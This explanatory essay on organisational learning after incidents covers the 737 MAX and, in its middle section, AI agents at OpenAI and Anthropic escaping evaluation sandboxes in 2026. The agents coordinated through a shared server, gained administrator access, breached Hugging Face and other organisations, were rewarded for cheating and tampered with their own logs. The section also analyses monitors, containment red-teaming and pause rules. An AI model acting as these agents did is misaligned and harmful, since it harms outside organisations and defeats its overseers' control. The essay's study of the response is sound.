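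### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what can happen between a quick fix and a reform. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the aircraft's nose was much too high relative to the oncoming air. Flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

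A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), they switched off the electric motor that adjusts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, then adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. Switching off the motor was part of a standard drill, but nobody had described this situation to the crew, so they had to discover for themselves that the drill would help.

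The captain recorded a warning light and disagreeing speed and altitude readings in the maintenance log, but not that the stall warning had shaken his control column or that the crew had used the cutout switches. Engineers worked on the symptoms he had listed, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. The next crew therefore did not learn that using the switches had brought the aircraft under control.

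Soon after the crash, on 7 November, the FAA issued emergency directive 2018-23-51, which gave airlines three days to revise their flight manuals. The new text listed the symptoms that a faulty sensor could cause and, without mentioning MCAS by name, instructed pilots to follow the existing drill for a runaway stabiliser, including use of the cutout switches.

This directive is best described as an interim measure, which applied one crew's solution to the whole fleet while Boeing worked on changing the software. Calling it an improvised fix would stretch the term, because it came after the crash, a regulator had approved it, and the drill was an old one. Like an improvised fix, though, it was issued while the hazard was still present on every other 737 MAX, and the FAA had only nine days' worth of information.

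In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that if MCAS remained as it was, a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life, assuming that 99 crews in 100 responded correctly when the fault occurred. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later published the estimate.

The estimated fifteen crashes were spread over decades of flying, so they were a weaker reason to ground the fleet than the total suggests. If each aircraft flew for 30 to 45 years, the estimate works out to about one crash per 10,000 to 14,000 aircraft-years. Roughly 300 aircraft were flying during the four months after the directive, for a total of about 100 aircraft-years, so the estimate implied roughly a 1% chance of another crash in that period. That risk may be too high for a passenger aircraft, but it helps explain why the people who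 accepted it did not see an emergency.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people. The FAA may have been extremely unlucky, but its estimate was more likely too low. The assumption about crews looks especially weak. When the FAA made the estimate, only two crews were known to have faced the fault in service, and one of them had crashed, so the FAA evidently expected the directive to make a large difference. The House committee's final report (2020) also describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic.

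The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report indicates that the pilots used the cutout switches. They then reported that they could not adjust the stabiliser by hand. The aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the hand wheel harder to turn. The electric system appears to have come back on shortly before the final dive. Experts have disagreed about how well the crew followed the rest of the procedure. Using the switches had saved an earlier flight under different conditions, but it did not save this one.

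Boeing was already revising the software. On 11 March, the day after the second crash, the FAA said it expected to require the change by April. By the end of the month Boeing had publicly described its main features. MCAS would compare two sensors, stay off if they disagreed, and act only once each time the nose rose too high. Pilots would always be able to overpower it by pulling back on the control column.

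That update would probably have prevented the failure behind both crashes, but it came too late. The FAA had relied on the directive to keep the risk acceptable in the meantime, and the directive required a great deal of pilots in a confusing emergency.

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and did not allow it back into service until November 2020. Directive 2020-24-02, issued that month, required much more than the planned update. Besides the changes to MCAS, it required the two flight-control computers to check each other's commands to the stabiliser. Boeing had added this check after FAA pilots found a further weakness in simulator tests in June 2019. Airlines had to separate some wiring, test the sensors and test-fly each aircraft before it carried passengers again. The FAA also required new simulator training for pilots.

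Some of these changes came from investigating hazards that had not caused either crash. The grounding gave people time to do this, but it was extremely expensive, and a regulator could not ground every fleet for twenty months whenever it found a fault.

The House committee also criticised how the FAA had delegated certification work to Boeing employees, and in December 2020 Congress passed a law tightening oversight of this delegation. In Argyris and Schön's terms, this response comes closer to double-loop learning, because lawmakers questioned the process that had approved the software as well as the software.

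### When quick fixes hinder reform and when they help

The claim that quick fixes remove the pressure for reform fits the nurses well. It also fits the Lion Air flight of 28 October, where the crew recovered and left the most important facts out of the log. It fits the emergency directive less well, because Boeing and the FAA started work on a permanent change soon after the first crash. The directive did not stop that work, but it made waiting seem safe.

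Harm probably explains much of this difference. After 189 deaths there will be pressure for reform whatever the crew or the regulator does next, but when a flight lands safely or every patient eventually gets the right drug, there may be none unless the people involved speak up. Quick fixes therefore threaten learning most after near misses and minor failures.

Small problems are also easier to hide when the person who works around them cannot remove the cause. The nurse could fetch linen in a few minutes, but changing the supply would have meant persuading another department. If the nurse had controlled the linen budget, the shortage might not have lasted long. Delay makes the problem worse because people get used to the workaround. Tyre and Orlikowski found that firms adapting to new technology made most of their changes soon after introducing it.

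Some reforms do depend on improvised experiments. The escape fire, for example, was Dodge's invention and later became part of firefighters' training. But an improvised fix is usually a bad experiment, because people try it once, often together with several other things, and badly want it to work. The software engineers who restarted half their system could not be sure which action had helped, and Dodge's survival did not show how an escape fire would behave in timber.

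Reform can also come from analysis that draws little on the original fix. A crew discovered that switching off the stabiliser motor could save the aircraft. Comparing two sensors is a different solution, and a better one because it does not rely on pilots diagnosing the fault within seconds. The most useful thing to learn from the crew's fix would have been that they had needed one.

An improvised fix is useful as an experiment only if people record what they saw, which attempts failed and which one seemed to succeed. Someone then has to try the fix under other conditions, preferably in a simulator or on a test system, and should compare it with options that were not available during the incident. A fix that fails this evaluation may still have been the right thing to do at the time.

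Organisations can make it more likely that they hear about improvised fixes. Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers be present for at least part of every shift, make it safe to raise problems, and act on what they hear. They noticed that managers who were physically present were more likely to find out about problems, but they did not test whether the full set of recommendations reduces failures. They also valued the nursing time lost to workarounds at $256,000 a year for a 200-bed hospital, though this was not a saving that any hospital had achieved.

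Following through on what staff raise may be the hardest part. One nurse said that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying". If a hospital urges staff to report more problems than it can deal with, they will eventually stop reporting them.

Interim measures can work well enough that people feel comfortable delaying the permanent change. Whoever approves one should therefore estimate the risk of relying on it until that change arrives, and should say what would make them stop operating sooner. The FAA estimated the risk, but it could also have recalculated it assuming that one crew in ten, rather than one in a hundred, would fail to respond correctly. If crashes rise in proportion to crew failures, the expected number of crashes would have been ten times higher, and the chance of another crash before the spring would have been nearer 10%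 than 1%.

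## How AI laboratories responded to incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it act over many steps, for example by writing and running programs. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company, and OpenAI kept them in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to stop the programs inside them from reaching other systems.

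Less than a week before the breach, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over one of its own servers, and it rebuilt the server. The rebuild fixed the flaw that staff knew about, but it also made continuing seem safe, as the FAA's emergency directive on the 737 MAX had.

Most of the public record comes from OpenAI itself, chiefly *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August. OpenAI had reasons to present itself well, although both documents contain some embarrassing admissions. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour the same day.

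### Six weeks of warnings

The first warnings appeared during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI let agents in training download software packages from an internal server running a program called Artifactory. The server had internet access, but many of the agents had no direct internet access. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, gradually coming to use the server as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

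OpenAI says in its technical report that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around that time. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that OpenAI uses to measure how well models can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

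With hindsight, this was probably the best chance to prevent the breach. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, although responders did not discover this until July. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack things, so the on-call staff may have thought an alert about hacking meant the test was going to plan. Outsiders can't tell how unreasonable the advice was without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

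Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders found signs that agents had controlled it as administrators, so they took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. The rebuilt server had been online for 46 hours and 50 minutes, and the evaluations had been running for about a day at most. Later that day, agents set up a new message board on the server.

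They then broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, credentials and some internal data. As far as OpenAI could reconstruct, they were trying to find answers to the test tasks.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network led responders to ExploitGym. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already done its own investigation, found the name of OpenAI's server, and replaced two of those credentials.

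Neither company had enough evidence to establish the link until they compared their findings, just as ASRS had needed reports from many crews to spot the 757 pattern.

### Why the rebuild was not enough

The rebuild was a reasonable repair. Responders removed a login that many agents had shared, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and limited the requests the server would accept. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed on 6 July, but the agents later succeeded by using a different, previously unknown flaw.

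The rebuild was largely improvised. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had the new server running about five and a half hours later. This speed was impressive, but it left very little time to ask what else might be wrong.

They kept the basic arrangement, in which agents without internet access shared a server that had it. Under this arrangement, one undiscovered flaw in the server was enough to let the agents reach the internet.

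The rebuild could not change the model either. During the weeks when agents had a message board and a route to the internet, OpenAI was training the model that later drove the breach. It has since reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, became more common as training went on. So did elaborate forms of cheating, which the training process then rewarded. OpenAI says this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. That caution seems fair, since a trend within a training run does not prove what caused later behaviour. If it did have this effect, the model would still have tended to write such messages after the server was wiped and the existing ones were deleted.

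ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky approaches. OpenAI had not recognised the danger of giving agents such tasks when it resumed testing after the rebuild.

The responders seem to have treated the incident as a compromised server, and so to have considered it over once they had a safe one. If they had seen it as agents from separate runs working together to get out, restarting the evaluations would have looked much riskier. In Schön's terms, they needed to reframe the problem. Some of the knowledge this required was already in the company, held by the team that had noticed the board in May and the responders who had described it in June.

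OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 was a much easier case. On 25 April that year, it released a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. After users complained, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but that it released the update anyway because formal evaluations and trials with users looked good. It promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could in future block a launch even if the evaluations and trials looked good.

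The rollback worked because OpenAI had an earlier version that people had already used without this problem. In July 2026, no earlier version of the server was known to be safe. In both cases, somebody noticed a warning in time, but decision-makers gave it less weight than the reasons for going ahead.

### The emergency measures and the August plan

OpenAI's next improvised fixes were much broader. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then stopped all ExploitGym runs, cut off outgoing network access from its research sandboxes, and removed the package server from that environment.

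Unlike a patch, a block on all outgoing traffic doesn't require anyone to guess which flaw agents will find next. But it also stops much legitimate research, so it could not last in that form. The model shutdown was also incomplete at first. OpenAI had reported all work with that family of models stopped by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another saved version.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced longer pauses. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it was reviewing research workloads one by one before letting them restart. The company was responding partly to the incident and partly to signs that an upcoming model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking. Like the grounding of the 737 MAX, these pauses gave staff time to look for problems beyond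 the one that had already caused harm.

OpenAI's plan, published on 26 August, is a deliberate reform that includes stronger isolation between research systems and the internet, and training intended to make agents stop or ask for help when a task is broken. OpenAI also extended its use of automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. These monitors had already covered many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the breach.

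The new rules require this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity, a substantial recurring expense that is a better sign of commitment than a promise to be more careful.

Other parts of the plan deal with the human decisions. OpenAI said it would define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, such as agents coordinating across separate runs, and how to respond at each level of severity. It would also specify which teams must take part and who has the authority to pause activity or approve a restart. These measures correspond closely to what went wrong between May and July. They appear under the heading "Changes made", but much of the text describes what the new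 protocol "will" do or what the company "is developing", so they were still partly intentions on 26 August.

The most concrete change is a 30-minute rule at OpenAI. When monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule matters mainly because it reverses the burden of proof. In June, the on-call staff knew the activity was real and let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have reason to stop a run if the alert was genuine or if they were unsure whether it was. This would have helped in June only if the alert had counted as severe, so the definitions of severity are very important.

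The rule might also have limited the damage on 19 July. The first alert that day came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store on OpenAI's cloud systems. A pause at about 12:33, half an hour after the alert, would have come before the agents read them.

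Even half an hour may be too long. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert after the monitors detect concerning activity, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything. On 11 July, only 26 minutes passed between the first leak of internal data from Hugging Face's servers and agents posting working credentials on the message board. OpenAI says it is building systems that could end an evaluation if staff do not respond quickly, and that it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

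OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting the types of behaviour involved. If the estimate used those improved monitors, it is a weak test of whether they would catch a different kind of incident. The estimate also covers only when staff would have received a page, not how they would have responded, and staff had received an alert in June.

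### The September escape

By September, OpenAI had stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. It had built what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of web content that agents could search and browse. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had also reduced the other connections through which models might get out, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication.

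On 20 September, a model in training got out and reached another company's chatbot through an error in how OpenAI had configured DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training in response and resumed on 1 October, according to its statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Some wire reports date the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement gives the 20th.

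OpenAI had warned in the August report that agents might find and abuse a single misconfiguration even if everything else in an environment was set up perfectly. Less than four weeks later, one of its models did so. The company had recorded the lesson but had not yet managed to apply it everywhere.

Still, OpenAI responded faster in September than in July. By its own dates, it paused training on the day of the September escape, whereas in July agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alert led it to stop them. This is probably the best evidence in the case that OpenAI's practice had changed. But the September escape was a single, small event in which a model reached a chatbot, so it would be unwise to infer from it how the company would handle a harder case.

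OpenAI used the 11-day pause to test its repairs much more severely than it had in July. It had teams of agents, running on its models that were best at hacking, try to break out of its research environments, a practice called red-teaming. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them, and a hidden way for isolated agents to communicate. OpenAI says it used these findings to strengthen its defences.

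In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. But another passage from the same day's announcement, quoted by Business Standard, says that agents found flaws in "almost every one" of the services OpenAI had kept connected, and that these flaws gave them limited internet access. Agents could therefore reach the internet to some extent, but apparently not both easily and undetected. That result is reassuring only if the monitors keep working and someone acts on what they report.

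One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security risk. But nobody had released a new version, so users of the existing release remained exposed. Similarly, staff had seen OpenAI's message board weeks before the company understood its importance.

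OpenAI published its account of these events, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October. By the company's account, the training environment was already offline when the model escaped from it, though many headlines treated training without the internet as a new decision. The pause mainly produced tighter containment and a new test for restarting. Intensive red-teaming became part of the safety case, a written argument with evidence that OpenAI uses to decide whether training can proceed securely.

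By 18 November 2026, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release. It was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI wrote that the July incident had shown why it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

In the summer, OpenAI tested models without many of the protections it gave to customers, because it assumed the sandbox would contain the models. It now assumes that any single layer of protection may fail. This is a bigger change than patching a server, and it comes close to what Argyris and Schön call double-loop learning, although the company has kept its underlying objective of building more capable models and measuring what they can do.

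OpenAI has been less clear about when the restrictions will end. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what those safeguards would look like. Without a stated condition, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI later reconnects because its safeguards have improved or because of commercial pressure.

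### Did OpenAI treat the problem as too ordinary?

Critics have accused OpenAI of treating the problem as more ordinary than it was, and much in the company's own chronology supports them. In June, staff saw agents from supposedly separate runs passing messages and handled it as a routine alert. In July, they handled the takeover of the server as a conventional security breach, with a patch, new credentials and a report to the software's developer. That response was poorly suited to a model that OpenAI was about to run many more times on the same tasks, though it would have been sensible for a human intruder who had used one known route.

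OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. This is probably true, and it would help explain why nobody put the evidence together. It also nearly concedes the critics' point, since people tend to sort a problem that fits no existing category into the nearest familiar one.

OpenAI has not been entirely consistent about how far it was at fault. Its technical report, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post published the same day says that they "should have", which accepts that staff or procedures fell short.

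The criticism is harder to sustain after July. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", stopped work on the model responsible, and delayed some of its most valuable research. Much of the August plan consists of standard security measures, such as separating systems and limiting what each can reach, but this does not make it complacent, because those measures would have made the escape harder. The plan also tries to change the models' behaviour, which an ordinary security review would not attempt.

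InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes posts by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who thought disconnecting the models from the internet would be harder than it sounded. The engineer explained in September that training depends on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and modify the training environments. Almost every post drew five to ten comments telling OpenAI to unplug its models.

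Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had raised a similar objection. He argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect require research teams to move into them, in places such as Iowa. He also doubted that a company acting alone would benefit enough to justify the burden. The offline world avoids part of this difficulty because agents can practise browsing without touching live websites. OpenAI's adoption of it suggests that disconnection was more practical than the objections implied, though the company says that securing its research had brought great cost and delay.

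Another concern is whether OpenAI staff feel able to raise problems. In the autumn, the company fired three safety researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this. In *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, they said they had never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. They also said they had raised concerns internally about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control.

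Outsiders cannot settle who is right from these statements. Companies have secrets that employees should keep, and a firing soon after an investigation is not necessarily a punishment for it. But the firings may affect colleagues in much the same way whatever OpenAI's reasons were. The August plan relies partly on employees reporting worrying behaviour, and employees who think OpenAI fired the three researchers for speaking up will be slower to do so themselves. A clearer public explanation would help, if OpenAI can give one without revealing what it wants to protect.

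### Anthropic looks through its own records

After OpenAI disclosed a breach on 21 July, Anthropic audited 141,006 evaluation runs. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured evaluations, the earliest of them in April. Anadolu Agency also reported, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), that one of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

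The audit is a good example of an organisation learning from somebody else's incident. Anthropic went back over runs that had presumably seemed unremarkable at the time, without waiting for another victim to come forward. Checking a small sample would probably have missed the three breaches. If each breach had come from one run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of those three runs.

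However, an audit finds breaches only after they happen. The earliest breach had gone unnoticed for about three months, so Anthropic's routine monitoring had evidently failed too. An audit of evaluation runs also does not cover what models did during training or when customers used them.

Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Halting the evaluations was the emergency measure. It prevented more breaches of the same kind while it lasted, but did not settle how to run such tests safely afterwards, which is a question for deliberate reform.

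In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by its models. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, following a broad review of its models' behaviour. Like counts of near misses, these disclosures depend on how hard a company looks, so they are a poor guide to whether incidents were becoming rarer.

InfoCom reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement of 23 October. The two companies had therefore reached similar policies within a few months of their first disclosures, which weakens Adler's worry about one company bearing the burden alone.

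In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems, but asked its employees to withhold some information, including the designs of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company and found further flaws. According to Hindustan Times, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

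## How causes are investigated, and by whom

Investigators try to establish what happened in an incident and why, so that an organisation can change the right thing. How much they find depends in part on their method, whether people will talk to them, and whether anyone can keep evidence from them.

An invented case illustrates the steps. A hospital patient is receiving morphine through a pump after surgery. The pharmacy has run short of its usual bags, which hold 1 milligram of morphine per millilitre, and has sent the ward bags five times as strong. That night a nurse hangs one of the new bags and selects "morphine 1 mg/ml", the first entry in the pump's menu. A second nurse checks the pump's settings against the prescription, and they match. The patient therefore gets five times the prescribed dose. Forty minutes later a nurse notices that he is breathing very slowly, a doctor gives him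 an antidote, and he recovers.

### From records to an explanation

Investigators start by preserving evidence, because it disappears quickly. By morning somebody may have thrown away the bag and connected the pump to another patient. The team sets both aside, copies the pump's log and the pharmacy's emails, and interviews staff separately before they settle on a common story.

The investigators then build a timeline, which often means reconciling sources that disagree. If the pump's clock is seven minutes slow, the second nurse's check may appear to come after the infusion began when it actually came before.

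The team then asks why each action made sense to the person at the time. *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, centres on this question. The nurse had chosen the first menu entry on every earlier shift, and it had always been right. She should have read the label, but that does not explain why a careful nurse didn't.

The nurse's reasons point to the conditions that contributed to the incident. The pharmacy had emailed the ward managers about the stronger bags, but the managers work days and she works nights. The new bags looked like the old ones. The correct menu entry was on the pump's second screen. The second nurse checked the pump against the prescription, but neither recorded the strength of the bag.

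Finally, the team tests its explanation against alternatives. A bench test can show whether the pump was faulty. The team can also ask other nurses to set up a pump with a new bag, without telling them what went wrong. If most of them choose the first entry, one nurse's carelessness explains very little. If nurses on another ward used the same bags correctly all week, the team needs to find out what was different there.

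Investigators of AI incidents follow much the same steps, with the great advantage that they can rerun the model, which isn't possible with a shift of human workers. They also face the unusual difficulty that the AI may have tampered with the evidence. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Investigators of such an incident need logs that the agents could not reach.

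### Three methods and one overdose

In a root cause analysis, a team works backwards from the harm by repeatedly asking why. For example, the team might find that a patient got too much morphine because the pump had the wrong setting. The nurse chose that setting because she did not know the pharmacy had substituted new bags. She did not know because the pharmacy had told only the managers, and it had told only them because it had no procedure for announcing substitutions. The team would probably recommend creating one.

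Another team might have started by asking why the pump accepted the setting, and ended at the design of its menu. Good teams follow several branches, but the method does not determine which branches to follow or when to stop.

In the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, an organisation's defences are layers with holes in them, and harm occurs when the holes line up. Reason distinguished active failures, which are slips by people in direct contact with the patient or machine, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that earlier decisions have left in the system.

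A team applying Reason's model to the overdose would examine the email, the label, the menu and the second check, each of which could have stopped the error. They would also see that one layer worked, because a nurse was watching the patient's breathing. The most useful finding might be that the second check added little protection, since both nurses relied on the same mistaken belief about the bag. The team might recommend a scanner that reads the bag's strength into the pump. The risk of thinking in layers is that people will keep adding them without asking why the existing ones failed together.

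Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a matter of control. In her method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), investigators name the constraint that the system failed to enforce. In this case, the constraint is that the pump's setting must match the bag. They then map everyone who helps enforce it, up to senior management, and ask what each person was responsible for, what they believed and what feedback they received.

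This would take the team well beyond the ward. The pharmacists believed the nurses knew about the change. The engineers who maintain the pump menus believed the menus matched the stock, because nobody told them about substitutions. The purchasing manager chose the stronger bags because they were available, and had no reason to think about pumps. All of them may have done their own jobs properly, but nobody was responsible for keeping the bags and menus consistent. A CAST team might recommend that purchasing release no substitute until the engineers have updated the pumps.

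That seems the best of the three recommendations, but the example is invented, and a good root cause analysis could have reached it too. CAST also takes longer, and a ward team may have no authority to question the purchasing manager. Underwood and Waterson (2014) applied three methods to a real train derailment at Grayrigg in England, including Leveson's approach and an investigation model based on Reason's. They concluded that all three could support systems thinking and that Reason's model remained viable. Investigators can learn from such comparisons what a method helps them see, but not whether its users go on to have fewer accidents.

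### The quarrel over root cause analysis

Root cause analysis has attracted the most criticism, partly because hospitals use it so much. In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Peerally and colleagues first object to the name because it encourages people to look for a single cause. They also argue that teams often prefer a simple, linear account to a messier but more accurate one.

Most of the paper's other objections concern how hospitals run the process. Investigators may lack training and time. Senior people can steer the conclusions, which the paper calls "political hijack". Teams treat each incident separately, so a hospital may not learn that many others have had the same kind of overdose. The results often don't reach the staff who should hear them, and the changes that follow may be weak or badly designed.

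The critics also describe a "problem of many hands". If the pump's manufacturer, the drug supplier and the hospital all contributed to an incident, none of them can fix the whole problem alone, and each can blame the others.

Defenders of root cause analysis accept much of this criticism. In *RCA²* (2015), the US National Patient Safety Foundation had already accepted that the term misleads people into expecting one cause. It kept the method but added a second "A" to the name, for actions, and advised hospitals to choose which events to investigate by the risk they reveal, which brings in near misses. On this view, hospitals have mostly done root cause analysis badly, and doing it better would answer the critics.

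That is a fair reply to complaints about training and time, most of which would also apply to an underfunded CAST team. It is less convincing against the objection about isolated incidents, because a hospital cannot solve that problem by improving its own analyses. Someone has to collect findings from many hospitals and have enough influence with manufacturers to get a pump redesigned.

### Knowing how it ended

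Whatever method they use, investigators know an outcome that the people they are investigating did not know at the time. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows that it happened.

Baruch Fischhoff showed in a 1975 experiment that people judge an outcome to have been more likely when they believe it happened. He gave readers a description of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told some of them that a particular ending had occurred and told others nothing about the result, then asked them all to estimate how likely each ending had been. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The average for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among readers told that the Gurkhas had won. In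 a follow-up, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but the knowledge still affected their estimates.

Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgements. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases, and varied only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings for care fell by 31 percentage points. Psychologists usually call this outcome bias rather than hindsight bias, because the anaesthetists were judging the quality of a decision, not how predictable its outcome was. The two biases probably reinforce each other in a real investigation.

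Fischhoff's follow-up suggests that telling investigators to be careful will not help much. It may be better to have some reviewers judge the decisions before they learn the result. Investigators can also collect alerts that turned out to be harmless, such as any that OpenAI's on-call staff had seen before the June 2026 alert.

### Blame and candour

Investigators also need people to tell them what happened, and people who expect punishment have good reason not to. Amy Edmondson found evidence of this in a study, published in 1996, of medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. She expected well-led teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership and relationships had higher rates of detected errors.

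Edmondson suspected that nurses in the hospital units with higher recorded error rates were more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the rates, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed errors. His ranking closely followed the recorded rates. The study covered only eight units and cannot rule out that the more open ones really did make more mistakes. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) later studied 23 newborn intensive-care units and found that lower-status staff felt less safe speaking up, but that status made less difference where leaders invited their views.

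In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reporting compulsory in aviation, kept the reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation safety network called GAIN, reports from air traffic controllers rose from 15 in the year before the law to 980 in its first year. Some of that increase must have come from the compulsion rather than the protection.

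There is still a good case for accountability. A surgeon who operates drunk should not escape discipline by filing a report, and an injured patient is entitled to know who did what. If nobody ever faces consequences, managers can also describe every reckless decision as a system failure. The usual compromise, which Reason and others call a "just culture", protects people who make honest mistakes but does not protect deliberate or reckless conduct. US veterans' hospitals apply it by excluding criminal and intentionally unsafe acts from root cause analysis and sending them to a separate inquiry.

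The line is hard to draw after a bad outcome, for the reasons Fischhoff and the anaesthetists illustrate. Reason recommended asking whether a comparable colleague would have done the same thing in the same situation. The nurse with the morphine would pass that test easily if her colleagues made the same choice in the simulation. The test works less well for executives, who have few comparable colleagues and often created the situation themselves.

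### Who holds the file

An organisation can investigate itself, commission an outsider, or face an investigator whose powers come from statute.

| Investigator | Access | Independence | Power to compel evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Usually the best: knows the systems and the people | Weak, especially when managers' decisions are in question | Managers can order staff to cooperate, but outsiders need not |
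| Commissioned outsider | Whatever the client agrees to provide | Can reach its own conclusions, but the client usually sets the scope | None |
| Statutory investigator | Broad, but often has to learn the technology | Strongest, if its budget and appointments are secure | Can demand documents and testimony |

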